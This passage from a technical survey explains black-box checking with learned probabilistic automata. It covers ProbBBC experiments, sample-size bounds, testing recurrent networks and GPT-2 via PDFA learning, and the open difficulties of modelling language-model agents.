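In this version of L*, each row of the table represents a history of both inputs and outputs, because "obstacle, beep" and "obstacle, stop" lead to different states. Each cell counts how often each output followed.

Two histories lead to the same state if every continuation produces each output with the same probability after both. The learner sees only frequencies, which differ by chance even when the probabilities are equal. It therefore separates two histories if the frequencies of some output differ by more than

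(1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) · √(½ ln(2/α))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations after the two histories, and α controls how often the test goes wrong. Tappler and colleagues set α to 0.05. The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a frequency is likely to stray from the probability behind it.

Suppose the learner has sent "obstacle" 50 times after a reset, and the controller missed 6 of the messages, or 12%. After the history "clear, stop", which leaves the controller idle, it missed 9 out of 100, or 9%. The difference of 3 percentage points is below the threshold of about 33, so the learner correctly treats the two situations as the same state. With so few observations, however, it would also merge them with a state in which the connection loses 30% of messages. The learner needs about 740 observations after each history to distinguish a loss rate of 10% from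 one of 20%, and about 74,000 to distinguish 10% from 11%.

A second rule separates two histories if some output has followed one but never the other, and the learner has enough observations of both. This rule finds many differences sooner, but it can split a single state in two when an output is rare.

If the learner has too few observations of some input, that input leads to an extra state called "chaos" in the hypothesis, and the learner collects more runs until no path leads there. To look for errors in a finished hypothesis, the learner steers the system towards randomly chosen states, with random inputs mixed in, and compares the hypothesis with all the recorded runs. Tappler and colleagues prove that the hypothesis converges to the correct MDP as the number of runs grows without limit, but they give no guarantee for any finite number of runs.

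In one experiment, a learner built a model of a robot that moves on a grid of different terrains and sometimes slips in the wrong direction. The true MDP has 35 states and 4 inputs. The learner found all 35 states, and its model gave a 96.5% chance of reaching the goal within 11 steps under the best strategy, compared with a true value of 96.2%. A passive learner with about the same amount of data found only 21 states, and its model gave a 23.1% chance.

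The active learner took 391,530 runs. Vaandrager and colleagues needed between pn and 4pn queries for deterministic protocols, which would be 140 to 560 queries for a machine of this size. The comparison is rough, but it shows that learning probabilities takes much more work than learning fixed answers.

The results were worse for the coin-flipping protocol. The learned model had 163 of the 272 states and gave probability zero to the most interesting failure, in which the two processes finish without agreeing. A model checker using this model would have reported that the failure was impossible. With the worst choice of inputs, its true probability is 10.7% if the protocol runs with no step limit, but only 0.17% within 40 steps. The 98,064 runs averaged fewer than six outputs each, so they had almost no chance of including it.

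### The checking loop with probabilities

In *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga build a checking loop around this learner and call it ProbBBC. It works as follows:

1. **Learn.** The learner builds a hypothesis, which is now an MDP.
2. **Find a strategy.** A probabilistic model checker computes the strategy that makes a given event, such as a crash, as likely as possible in the hypothesis. It also returns the exact probability of the event under that strategy.
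3. **Try the strategy.** The tester runs it on the system many times and counts how often the event occurs.
4. **Compare.** A statistical test (Student's t-test) decides whether the observed frequency differs from the predicted probability by more than chance would explain. If it does, the loop looks for the shortest recorded history after which some output was clearly more or less frequent than predicted, and the learner uses it to refine the hypothesis.
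5. **Test at random.** If the comparison reveals no error, random tests look for other differences between the hypothesis and the system. The loop stops when they find none.

In step 3, the strategy's next input depends on the current state, which the tester can't see. The tester therefore follows the run in the hypothesis, where the outputs determine the state because the MDP is deterministic. If the system produces an output that is impossible in the hypothesis, the loop goes straight back to learning. All runs from step 3 also go into the learner's table.

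In the special case of a deterministic system, the model checker finds a violation exactly when the highest probability of violating the requirement is 1.

The result is an estimated probability and a strategy that achieves it. This is good evidence that the event can be at least about that likely, but weaker evidence that it can't be more likely, because the loop may have missed a better strategy.

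### What the experiments found

Shijubo and colleagues compared ProbBBC with an earlier method, probabilistic black-box reachability checking, which Bernhard Aichernig and Martin Tappler published in 2019. Both methods alternate between learning an MDP and computing a strategy, but the earlier one learns passively, from runs that mostly follow the best strategy so far, with an occasional random input. It handles only requirements about reaching some state, whereas ProbBBC accepts any safety property in LTL.

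Every system in the comparison was a simulated MDP, so a model checker could compute the true answer. Each experiment ran 20 times. The table gives the average probability that each method achieved for six of the 24 tasks. The last column is for ProbBBC without steps 3 and 4, so that it relies on random tests alone to find errors:

| System | States | Event | True maximum | ProbBBC | Aichernig and Tappler | ProbBBC, random tests only |
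|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQTT message broker | 62 | Crash within 17 steps | 81.5% | 80.8% | 81.5% | 80.5% |
| TCP server | 156 | Crash within 17 steps | 77.1% | 76.8% | 77.1% | 1.9% |
| Slot machine | 471 | Top prize within 17 steps | 51.0% | 50.7% | 48.0% | 3.0% |
| Small grid | 35 | Robot reaches goal within 10 steps | 61.8% | 61.7% | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| Large grid | 72 | Robot reaches goal within 13 steps | 67.1% | 67.2% | 6.8% | 10.0% |
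| Coin-flipping protocol | 272 | Protocol finishes within 20 steps | 25.0% | 25.1% | 21.8% | 11.3% |

(MQTT is a messaging protocol for small connected devices.)

In each of the 24 tasks, ProbBBC's average result was at least 97.5% of the true maximum. Aichernig and Tappler's method fell short of that in 12 tasks according to the full results, although the paper's text gives 11. Shijubo and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the method reusing the best strategy found so far, which can keep it from finding a better one.

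It was weak only on tasks where the event is a prize, a goal or the end of a protocol. On the two systems with crashes, it was as good as ProbBBC. The last column matters more to a tester looking for failures. On the TCP server, running the predicted strategy raised the average from 1.9% to 76.8%. As in the deterministic loop, the model checker's predictions indicate which errors the learner should correct first.

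Fewer distinct outputs sometimes helped. In a variant of the slot machine, the tester can see only which reels show a bar and cannot tell an apple from an unspun reel. Several states that behave alike then also have the same output, and the learned models shrank from about 160 states to about 50. The passive method did worse on this variant, probably because it needs more varied runs to tell states apart when many have the same output.

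The experiments allowed a large number of steps for such small systems, from 1.2 million for the TCP server to 15 million for the slot machine. ProbBBC took around three and a half hours to find a nearly optimal strategy on randomly generated grids with 196 states, and the time grew somewhat faster than the cube of the number of states.

### The cost of measuring a probability

If a tester runs the same strategy N times, with a reset before each run, Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed frequency differs from the true probability by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). To keep this risk below δ, the tester needs

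N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs, rounded up. To estimate a probability within 0.01 at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, which gives 18,445 runs. ProbBBC can choose its sample size by this formula, but in the main experiments Shijubo and colleagues fixed it at 5,000, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.019.

The formula contains neither the number of states nor the length of a run, so it applies equally to a coffee machine and a self-driving car. But the number of runs needed grows quickly with precision. A margin of 0.001 requires about 1.84 million runs. If each run lasts 30 seconds, even the 18,445 runs take more than six days, and they test only one strategy. Each time the loop refines the hypothesis and computes a new strategy, the tester has to start counting again.

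A margin of 0.01 says very little about a rare failure. If a robot hits someone in one run out of 10,000, an estimate of zero is well within the margin. The tester may also never see the failure at all:

| True failure rate | Expected failures in 18,445 runs | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.18 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.018 | 1.8% |

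If none of the 18,445 runs fails, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 6,200, by the same reasoning as for random tests of deterministic systems. To lower this limit to one in a million, the tester needs about three million runs without a failure, which would take almost three years at 30 seconds each.

A learned model helps when a failure is rare only because random inputs seldom create the right conditions. In the TCP server, for example, the crash becomes likely once the strategy sends the right messages. If the failure is rare under every strategy, a model helps much less. The learner then has to wait for the rare event like any other tester, and the hypothesis gives it probability zero until it occurs. Any states that can be reached only through that event also remain unexplored until then, even if they are dangerous.

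### Liveness without a state bound

For deterministic systems, confirming that something good never happens required either a bound on the number of states or a way to compare internal states. *Black-box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems* (Esparza and Grande, 2023) presents a method that needs neither for systems that behave randomly and have finitely many states. At each step, the tester can only continue the run or restart.

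Suppose an alarm must eventually fall silent for good. A run violates this requirement if the alarm keeps recurring forever. After the nth restart, the tester runs the system in blocks of 2n steps. At the end of each block, the tester checks the second half of the run so far and restarts if it contains no alarm. After four restarts, for example, each block has 8 steps, so the tester checks the last 4 steps at step 8, the last 8 at step 16, and the last 12 at step 24. Each restart lengthens the blocks, which gives the next run more time to sound the alarm again.

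Esparza and Grande prove that if violations have any positive probability, the restarts eventually stop with probability 1, and the run after the last restart violates the requirement. The tester can never be certain that a restart was the last one, but can become more confident as the run continues. On a grid with about 500 million states, the last restart came after an average of 4 to 8 million steps, depending on how quickly the blocks grew. In another experiment, the method found a fault in a distributed voting protocol after an average of 13,645 steps, while a specialised model checker ran out of time.

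The method doesn't learn a model, so it can't identify inputs that make a violation more likely. It is useful when the system runs by itself and the violation is not too rare.

### Reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards and penalties which action to take in each situation. Researchers usually describe its environment as an MDP, which makes the trained agent a strategy for that MDP.

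To test such an agent with a learned model, the tester has to decide what the system under test includes. If the learner explores only the environment, the tester chooses the actions and the agent takes no part. The model checker can then find a good strategy, but this doesn't show how the agent behaves. To test the agent, the learner has to treat the agent and its environment as one system. The inputs are then events outside the agent's control, such as an obstacle appearing in front of it or a patch of wet floor.

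The grid experiments with ProbBBC explored only the environment and involved no trained agent. Shijubo and colleagues present them as a way to build controllers.

Some recent research uses automata learning to train agents better. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) describes several methods that alternate between training an agent and inferring an automaton from its experience. In one of them, by Abadi and Brafman, the learner groups histories that seem to give the same probabilities for the next state, much as Tappler and colleagues do. It then learns a Mealy machine that assigns each history to its group, and uses this machine to plan the agent's actions. The automaton gives the agent a kind of memory for events that matter later. These methods learn a model, as black-box checking does, and some also use counterexamples to correct it, but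 they aim to increase reward rather than to decide whether a system meets a safety requirement.

Tests of finished agents usually work more directly. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) defines a test case as an initial state of the environment. The tester starts the environment in that state, lets the agent act until the run ends, and checks whether the final state counts as a failure. The tester sees the interaction between agent and environment but nothing inside either of them. This is fully black-box testing, but it requires neither a learned state machine nor a model checker. *Gimitest* (2026), which introduces a tool for testing agents, also uses an MDP to define the problem rather than learning one from the system's behaviour. It extends the definition to agents that see only part of the state and to groups of agents.

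Tappler has also worked on this more direct kind of testing. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites two papers he co-authored on testing agents, one on search-based testing and one on concentrating tests where the agent's decisions matter most.

Of the methods in this section, only ProbBBC runs the full loop of learning, model checking, trying the strategy and testing the hypothesis, and its published experiments include no trained agent. Applying it to a real agent would soon run into the problem of the missing beep, because the agent may receive a camera image with thousands of details while the adapter reports only "moving" or "stopped". If a random detail that the adapter leaves out affects what the agent does several steps later, the outputs no longer determine the state, so the process isn't a deterministic MDP.

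Testers can partly avoid this problem in simulators, many of which let them fix the seed of the random number generator. If the agent is also deterministic, every run is then repeatable, and the basic loop works again with one run per query instead of thousands. But the result covers only the sequence of random events that this seed produces, so an agent that avoids every collision with one seed may still cause a collision with another.

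## Can it check neural networks that read sequences?

Some neural networks read a sequence of symbols and output yes or no. A security tool might use one to check whether a log of system events looks normal. Such a network is easier to test than an agent in a random environment because it always gives the same output for the same sequence.

### Why a recurrent network suits the method

A recurrent neural network reads its input one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and computes a new hidden state from the old one and the next symbol. After the last symbol, a final calculation turns the hidden state into "accept" or "reject". A finite automaton works the same way but has a finite number of states.

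A membership query is a single pass through the neural network, and a reset only has to restore the initial hidden state. The tester doesn't have to adjust waiting times or translate network packets. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020), random testing ran about 3,100 queries per second. By contrast, learning a model of one SSH server took two days.

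The troublesome assumption is the limit on the number of states. To recognise balanced brackets, for example, a system has to count how many are still open. An automaton with N states cannot keep this count if the brackets are nested deeply enough, but a network can in principle store it in its hidden state. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) points out that some recurrent networks match no finite automaton, so L* may never finish.

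A simple task doesn't guarantee a simple network either. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained 30 networks to imitate random automata with at most 30 states each. The models they then learned from these networks had 319 states on average. The extra states presumably describe the networks' mistakes.

### Extracting an automaton from a network

Researchers have extracted automata from recurrent networks since the 1990s. Early methods divided the possible hidden states into regions and treated each region as one state of an automaton.

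In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav combined this idea with L*. Their program answers membership queries by running the network. For an equivalence query, it compares the L* hypothesis with a second automaton built from regions of hidden states. If the two disagree about a sequence, the program runs the network on that sequence to find out which is wrong. It gives L* the sequence as a counterexample if the hypothesis is wrong, and divides the regions more finely if the second automaton is wrong.

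Khmelnitsky and colleagues note that agreement between the two automata does not prove either matches the network, since both are approximations. The program also has to read the hidden state, so the method is not black-box. The method was useful for finding sequences that a network classifies wrongly, although verification was not its main purpose.

### Learning only the violations

A tester can check a requirement by learning an automaton for everything the network accepts and running a model checker on it. Mayr and colleagues instead learn only the violations, which are sequences that the network accepts although the requirement forbids them. Their algorithm, Bounded-L*, is a version of L* in which a cell of the observation table contains "yes" only if the sequence is a violation. It replaces the equivalence queries with random tests, using Angluin's sample sizes for a PAC guarantee. It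 stops when all tests pass or the automaton reaches a maximum number of states.

If the final automaton accepts any sequence, the network certainly violates the requirement, because at least one cell contains a "yes" that came from the network. The automaton also approximately describes all the violations. If it accepts nothing and all tests passed, then with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of randomly drawn sequences are violations.

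When the learner stops at the maximum size with some tests still failing, Mayr and colleagues can calculate only a larger error limit. In one set of runs, the limit rose from 0.0005 to 0.009 on average.

The learner only needs to check individual sequences, so the requirement does not have to be an automaton. It can instead be a context-free grammar, such as one that allows only sequences with balanced brackets. No model checker could handle every requirement of this kind, because no algorithm can decide, for every automaton and every context-free grammar, whether the automaton accepts only sequences that the grammar allows.

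However, the learned automaton does not help find the first violation. Until a violation is found, the learner's table contains only the empty sequence and the single symbols, all marked "no", so only the random tests can find a longer violation. The automaton is useful only afterwards, when it shows what the violations have in common.

The guarantee measures violations as a share of all the sequences drawn, not of those the network accepts. A network that accepts only one random sequence in 20,000 would meet a limit of ε = 0.0001 even if every sequence it accepts were forbidden.

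### What the case studies found

The table shows average times for the strictest settings that Mayr and colleagues used in each case:

| Training data | Requirement | Result | First violation | Learning the violations | Learning the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets of one kind | Accepts only balanced brackets | No violation | – | 1.4 s | 12 s |
| Cruise control | No braking unless the driver has accelerated since the last time | No violation | – | 0.5 s | Not finished after 200 s |
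| Online shop | No purchase with an empty cart | Violated | 2.6 s | 191 s | 31 s |
| Online shop | No two purchases in a row | Violated | 42 s | 250 s | 31 s |
| System logs | No log with message types absent from normal logs | Violated | 1.3 s | 456 s | Not reported |
| Human DNA | Accepts only sequences with a certain pattern, the TATA box | No violation | – | 868 s | Never finished |

Learning only the violations was faster than learning the whole network when there were no violations, because the learner then had almost nothing to build. For the shop, it was slower.

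Mayr and colleagues had planted the shop's faults in the training data to see whether the method would find them. The network scored 100% on its test data, so its accuracy did not reveal the faults. The learned automaton showed that the network accepted a purchase with an empty cart whenever the user had opened a session and viewed the product list.

The log classifier had a fault that nobody had planted. It accepted some logs containing message types found in none of the normal training logs, although it never mistook an anomalous log for a normal one on 33,600 test logs. The automaton showed that such a message could appear at the start of a log. The requirement it violated came from patterns in the training data, so someone who knows the system would still have to decide how serious the fault is.

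The cruise-control network shows what can go wrong when a tester learns the whole network before checking it. Five of the learned automata violated the requirement, but the network rejected every counterexample. Mayr and colleagues then drew two million sequences for each of these automata and still found no real violation. They see avoiding this problem as an advantage of learning only the violations. But black-box checking would have used the first spurious counterexample to correct the hypothesis, so the experiment shows a weakness in checking only once, after learning, rather than in the full loop.

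Whether a network passes can also depend on luck. Another network learned brackets of two kinds and classified 99.6% of its validation data correctly. Only one of the five runs at each setting found a violation.

The method can also compare two networks without a specification of their task, by looking for sequences that one network accepts and the other rejects. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on a small formal language and another on part of it. Both passed the check that they accept only sequences from the full language, but the comparison found that they differ on some sequences, such as the empty sequence, which the second network rejects.

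### The full loop on a recurrent network

Khmelnitsky and colleagues apply black-box checking to recurrent networks and call the result property-directed verification. A counterexample is a sequence that the hypothesis accepts and the specification forbids, and it is real if the network accepts it too. If the model checker finds none, random tests search only for sequences that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. Once the hypothesis passes the model check, every sequence it accepts is allowed, so any violation by the network must be among the sequences the hypothesis rejects. A pass gives the same kind of PAC guarantee as before, though the loop may never finish.

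For each of the 30 networks trained on random automata, Khmelnitsky and colleagues also made up to five specifications, 138 in total. A network that had learned its automaton perfectly would have satisfied all of them. They compared three methods, with a limit of ten minutes per run:

| | Random testing | Learn first, then check | Property-directed verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications with a violation found | 122 | 30 | 109 |
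| Average time | 92 s | 444 s | 21 s |
| Average membership queries | 286,063 | 3,701,916 | 28,318 |
| Average length of counterexample | 111 | 7 | 11 |

As in the protocol experiments, the full loop did far better than learning first, and its final hypotheses averaged 26 states instead of 319. The comparison with random testing is less clear, because random testing found 13 more violations and much of its extra time comes from a stricter stopping rule. At the chosen settings, its formula requires it to run about 16.6 million tests before it can report a pass, whereas the full loop needs only about 16,600 in its first round. If the 16 runs of random testing that found nothing continued to the time limit, they account for about 70 of the 92 seconds.

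The benchmark also favors random testing, because violations were common. Khmelnitsky and colleagues accepted any network with more than 95% accuracy on its training data, and a network that is wrong about several sequences in a hundred will soon fail a random test. They did not compare the methods on networks where violations are rare, which is where a learned model should help most.

The hypothesis can also show that a violation is part of a pattern. One network wrongly accepted the sequence a b c e e. In the hypothesis, a b c e formed a loop, so Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated that part up to 100 times. The network wrongly accepted all of these longer sequences too. They found such patterns for 81 of the 109 violations.

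They also tested seven networks trained to recognise chains of contact between people, which could help trace an infection. The specification allowed only chains in which each person had met the next at some point. The full loop and random testing both took less than half a second on average, while learning a model first and then checking it took almost 11 minutes. The full loop's counterexamples always had two people, and its hypotheses had only two states. Random testing's counterexamples averaged 13 people, which makes the wrong link harder to find.

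### Probabilities instead of yes or no

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An automaton that describes this needs a probability distribution in each state. Such an automaton is usually called a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton, or PDFA.

*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L* to learn probabilistic deterministic finite automata (PDFAs) from language models. The learner treats two prefixes as the same state if the probabilities that follow them differ by no more than a set tolerance. It needs far fewer runs than a learner that sees only random outputs, because each query returns probabilities. However, the tester needs access to these probabilities, and a chat service may return only text. *PDFA Distillation via String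 Probability Queries* (2024) describes an algorithm inspired by L# that needs only the probability of a whole string.

Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, applied the idea to GPT-2, an early language model. A small automaton written by hand determined which words could come next, so the learner had to learn only GPT-2's choices among those words.

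In one experiment, GPT-2 completed "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in" with one of ten subjects, and the learned automaton kept the two most likely. The results depended on how the software split words into tokens:

| Sentence | With a space before each word | Without the space |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | art 72%, math 28% |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 65%, business 35% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

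"Medicine" is a single token with the space, but without it the word splits into "med", "ic" and "ine", and the learner multiplies three probabilities. The adapter here includes how words are split, so an apparently minor setting can change what a tester concludes about bias.

In another experiment, GPT-2 generated numbers between 0 and 1, one digit at a time. After 30 seconds of learning, statistical tests could not distinguish 10,000 numbers generated by the learned automaton from 10,000 generated by GPT-2. When GPT-2 could choose from 994 tokens of one or more digits, the finer tests showed a difference, even after 300 seconds of learning.

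### Model checking a language model's output

A tester can also build a model directly from the probabilities the network gives to tokens, without L*. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) follows only the most likely tokens at each step and calculates, for example, the probability of a biased text. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, add a bound on the error.

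The program starts from one input and follows every next token with a probability of at least 0.5%. It combines the rest into a single state called "low probability". It also stops extending any text whose total probability falls below 0.01%, or which is still unfinished after 20 tokens. The result is a Markov chain, which is an MDP without inputs. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability of producing a text with a given property. The true probability lies between this value and this value plus the total probability of the unexplored branches. If that range is too wide, a refinement loop explores the most important of these branches.

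Spieker and colleagues tested a small model that plans manufacturing steps for machine parts. Each plan has to start by shaping the part, and any finishing has to come last. One version of the model chose the right plan for every part in its test set, but unexplored texts still held 9.3% of its probability. Software would never produce those texts if it always picked the most likely token, but it sometimes would if it picked tokens at random in proportion to their probability.

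In all but the two versions with the least training, the explored texts contained no plan in the wrong order. For the version with the most training, such plans therefore have a probability of at most 2.6% on average. The program cannot show that the probability is zero, because the unexplored texts could contain such plans.

A larger model, with 87 million parameters, writes chemical formulas as text. The program took about eight minutes per prompt to build a chain, which had 13,150 states on average. It found no valid molecule for 110 of the 200 prompts.

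This is close to the full loop, since it includes model checking and refinement. But each state is all the text so far, and the program never merges states. Unlike a learned automaton, the chain therefore can't predict what happens on sequences that nobody has tried, such as longer texts or other prompts.

### State machines of language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as running a command or searching a database, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Engineers can write a state machine of an agent by hand, infer one from logs, or learn one by querying the agent.

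The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that engineers define in advance, in which the language model is a component that may choose anything. It also describes AgentProof, which checks a graph of an agent's workflow against safety policies by forming a product much like the one in black-box checking. Such a check can find design mistakes, but the real agent may not behave as the model assumes.

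Other researchers infer the model from logs. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 runs of an agent trying to break into each of 12 vulnerable computers. A language model sorted the agent's commands and the computers' replies into categories, and a passive learning algorithm then merged the runs into a Markov chain. On one machine, after the agent had found the weakness, it succeeded immediately in 30% of cases and explored further first in the rest. Every path in that chain eventually led to success. But 20 successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%, at 95% confidence, and a chain built from them can't include a failure that didn't occur in any of them.

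*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds state machines from twelve public collections of logs. The machines have only 7 to 43 states, because each state stands for the agent's most recent action. They help predict failures while an agent is running, but keeping track of only the last action causes problems for many safety requirements. Suppose one log contains "confirm, search, pay" and another "search, stop". The machine uses the same state for both searches, so it also allows "search, pay", a payment without confirmation that the agent may never make.

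A tester would have to try that prediction on the agent, as in black-box checking. As of October 2026, no published study appears to run the full loop of queries, model checking and refinement on a language-model agent. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also see a notable gap in research on explicit models of agents.

One difficulty is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token messages. A learner needs a short list of inputs, such as "the user confirms" or "the search fails", and the adapter has to turn each into actual text. The agent might respond differently to another wording, so one wording can't represent them all, just as one photograph of an obstacle can't represent all obstacles.

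The outputs need categories too. In *ATLAS*, a language model creates them after seeing the logs, but an active learner needs them from the start. If the categories are too broad, they hide violations or make the agent's behaviour look random. If they are too narrow, almost every run looks new. A mistake by the model that assigns the categories can also look like a new state of the agent.

The agent's context is another difficulty. The language model usually receives the conversation so far before each action, so any earlier detail can affect any later choice. Two histories lead to the same state only if the agent would behave identically after both, and a tester has little reason to expect this of two different conversations. A reset also has to remove any notes the agent has kept and restore every file and database it has changed.

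All this means that queries take a lot of resources, so *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) rejects L* for agents and learns from two to ten recorded runs instead. At one minute per run, the 391,530 runs that Tappler and colleagues needed for their 35-state grid would take about 272 days, although a tester could run many copies of the agent at once.
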